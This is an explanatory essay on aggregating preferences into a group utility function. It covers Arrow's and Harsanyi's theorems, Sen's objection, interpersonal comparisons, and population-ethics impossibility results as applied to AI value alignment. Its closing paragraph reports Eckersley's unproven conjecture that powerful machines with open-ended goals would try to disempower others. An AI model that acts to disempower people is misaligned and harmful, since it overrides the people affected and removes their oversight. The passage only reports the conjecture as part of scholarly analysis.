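The sisters could also provide more information than a ranking. If they grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent", ranking the options by their median grade meets adapted versions of all five conditions. But the sisters have to mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards might differ widely, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Cardinal utilities don't help either, unless we can compare how strong the sisters' preferences are.

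Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't show that any actual group lacks a utility function. The sisters' point totals, for example, are a utility function for their group. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, nobody would require the new group ranking to correspond to the old one in any particular way. Someone who wants to represent only the values people actually have can drop Independence for this reason. But usually, many group rankings respect everything the members agree on, and she still has to choose among them.

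### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Another economist, John Harsanyi, started with preferences between lotteries. His aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
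3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If at least one of those members also prefers it, the group prefers it.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by the expected value of

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive.

The third premise implies that the group is indifferent between two lotteries if each member has the same expected utility under both, so the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each member an expected utility halfway between those of the original lotteries, and the same is true for the group. This also holds for mixtures in any other proportion, with the expected utilities weighted accordingly. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted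 sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

Harsanyi thus assumed that the group has a utility function and worked out what form it must take. The doctor who would rather toss a coin for the kidney rejects his second premise. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that someone who values equality may reject the third. Suppose one coin toss will make two people both happy or both miserable, and another will make one happy and the other miserable. Each person has an even chance of happiness either way, so the third premise requires indifference between the tosses. But someone who values equality may prefer the first, because only it is certain to leave the two people equal.

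The theorem also leaves the weights undetermined. Suppose moving gives Nadia a utility of 1 and her husband Karim 0.5, while staying gives her 0.75 and him 0.9. With equal weights, staying has the higher total, 1.65 to 1.5. But doubling all of Nadia's utilities would represent her preferences just as well, and moving would then have the higher total, 2.5 to 2.4. To decide which sum to use, the couple need to know how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of his.

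### Sen's objection

Harsanyi thought he had justified utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen disagreed because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from choices between gambles and need not measure well-being. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

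For example, suppose two people are so cautious that each one's utility is the square root of his well-being. One policy gives them well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A utilitarian prefers the first, because total well-being is 100 under the first and 72 under the second. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the second, because √36 + √36 = 12 and √100 + √0 = 10.

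Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. Utilitarians could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but the term didn't specify exactly how much better. If that is right, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague idea precise, rather than confusing utility with some other quantity.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen differently. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being and assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries without violating Harsanyi's premises. Given some technical conditions, they prove that each person's well-being must then be one of that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions.

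The example of the two cautious people shows why. The utilitarian prefers 100 and 0 to 36 each, and she also prefers 0 and 100 to 36 each. If she gives the two people's utilities weights a and b, she needs 10a > 6a + 6b and 10b > 6a + 6b. Adding these gives 10(a + b) > 12(a + b), which is impossible for positive weights. So she must either deny that well-being and utility differ in this way or reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Sen's objection still has some force, because a utilitarian who is sure that caution and well-being are different things can reject a premise. Either way, the dispute is about what the group's utility function measures, not whether it exists.

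### Comparing one person with another

Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons of well-being between people have no scientific content, and Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Sen replied by asking whether the emperor Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can say that it didn't without measuring anyone's well-being precisely.

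Pivato (2010) adds in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that people already compare different minds when they think about their own lives. A woman who judges that she enjoys the piano more than she did as a teenager is comparing herself with someone who had different tastes and beliefs. But she can remember being that teenager, and she has no such access to her neighbour's mind. Ng defends more exact comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, drawing on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

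Sen proposed using a range of weights when people's utilities can be compared only roughly. Suppose a unit of Nadia's utility counts for between half and twice as much as a unit of Karim's. Moving raises her utility by 0.25 and lowers his by 0.4, so it is better only if her units count for more than 1.6 times as much as his. Moving is better under some weights in the range and worse under others, so the couple have no ranking of the two options. If moving lowered Karim's utility by only 0.1, it would be better under every weight in the range. Rough comparisons give a group a set of utility functions, which can rank more pairs of options than unanimity would but fewer than a single function.

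### Choosing how many people there will be

Harsanyi's theorem takes the members of the group as given, but some decisions affect who will exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of software that allocates medical resources and so trades off lifespan, quality of life and fertility. Eckersley concludes that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function, based on results in population ethics, the study of how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare.

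The simplest of these results comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Consider four populations, where a welfare of 100 is an excellent life and anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million people at 100 |
| Q | The same million at 101, and 999 million more at 1 |
| R | 1 billion people at 2 |
| S | 1 billion people at 3 |

Arrhenius's theorem has four conditions, all of which apply only when other things are equal:

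1. Dominance Addition: raising everyone's welfare and adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse. So Q is not worse than P.
2. Inequality Aversion: if a well-off group lives alongside a large enough group of much worse-off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to share any given level in between. So R is at least as good as Q.
3. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better. So S is better than R.
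4. Quality: some equal population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. So P is at least as good as S.

(Inequality Aversion and Quality guarantee only that suitable population sizes exist. The example supposes that these sizes are large enough.)

In a complete ranking, "not worse" means "at least as good". The first three conditions then imply, by transitivity, that S is better than P, which contradicts the fourth. No complete and transitive ranking can meet all four, so no utility function can either. Eckersley argues that learning the function from people wouldn't help, because the same conflict will appear in their answers.

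### Leaving some populations unranked

Eckersley recommends leaving some pairs unranked, and proves that one unranked pair is not enough. Suppose a ranking leaves only P and S unranked and meets the first three conditions in full, with Q at least as good as P. By transitivity, S is better than P, so the pair is ranked, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any other single pair in the circle, so at least two must be unranked. For example, a ranking could put S above R and R above Q, and leave P unranked against all three.

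Eckersley calls a condition "uncertainly satisfied" if the ranking leaves open the comparison that the condition requires, and concludes that at least two conditions must have this status. This is slightly too pessimistic about Dominance Addition, which requires only that Q not be worse than P. If the two are unranked, Q isn't worse. Quality, however, requires P to be at least as good as S, which isn't the case if they are unranked.

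A machine could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. Eckersley proves the general result that, in a circle of n conditions, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more of being violated.

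Arrhenius had already considered gaps in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), and doubted that they would solve the problem. If welfare is all that matters and we can compare it between people, it is unclear why we couldn't compare a population of excellent lives with one of lives barely worth living. Gaps are more plausible if other values, such as liberty, matter too. But we can stipulate that the populations are equal in those respects, and then it is again unclear why we couldn't compare them.

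### Rejecting one condition

A defender of utility functions can simply give up one of the conditions. Each of these three scores is a utility function for the four populations:

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| Q | 1,100 million | 1.1 | 10,100 |
| R | 2,000 million | 2 | 200 |
| S | 3,000 million | 3 | 300 |

Total welfare violates only Quality, and average welfare violates only Dominance Addition. The third score, based on a principle from the philosopher Theodore Sider, violates only Inequality Aversion. It ranks people from best off to worst off and gives each person slightly less weight than the one before (here, 1% less).

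Each choice has a drawback. Ranking by total welfare leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Ranking by average welfare can make it better to add one tormented person than many happy ones. If a million people have welfare of 100, adding one person at −100 lowers the average by about 0.0002, while adding a million people at 50 lowers it to 75. Sider rejected his own principle because it favours inequality.

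Giving up Dominance Addition doesn't solve the problem either, because Arrhenius's 2000 theorem replaces it with other conditions that are also hard to reject. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead, but in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves a further theorem that replaces the ban on that conclusion with a weaker condition.

These theorems make every utility function for populations look unattractive in some way, but they don't rule out that one is correct. People's intuitions about populations may be inconsistent, as their other beliefs sometimes are, in which case people would have to give up at least one of those intuitions.

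Eckersley replies that people disagree about which condition to give up, so it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a system with power over people's lives. This is a good reason not to let a programmer settle the question for everyone, but it doesn't show that the correct ranking has gaps. A machine with gaps in its ranking also needs a way to handle options it can't rank. Eckersley suggests several, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, but concedes that none is ideal.

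Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with goals that are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while machines with uncertain goals will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper doesn't prove either conjecture. The choice of ranking may not matter for some decisions. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, for example, raises the possibility that all the rival rankings favour the same climate policy.
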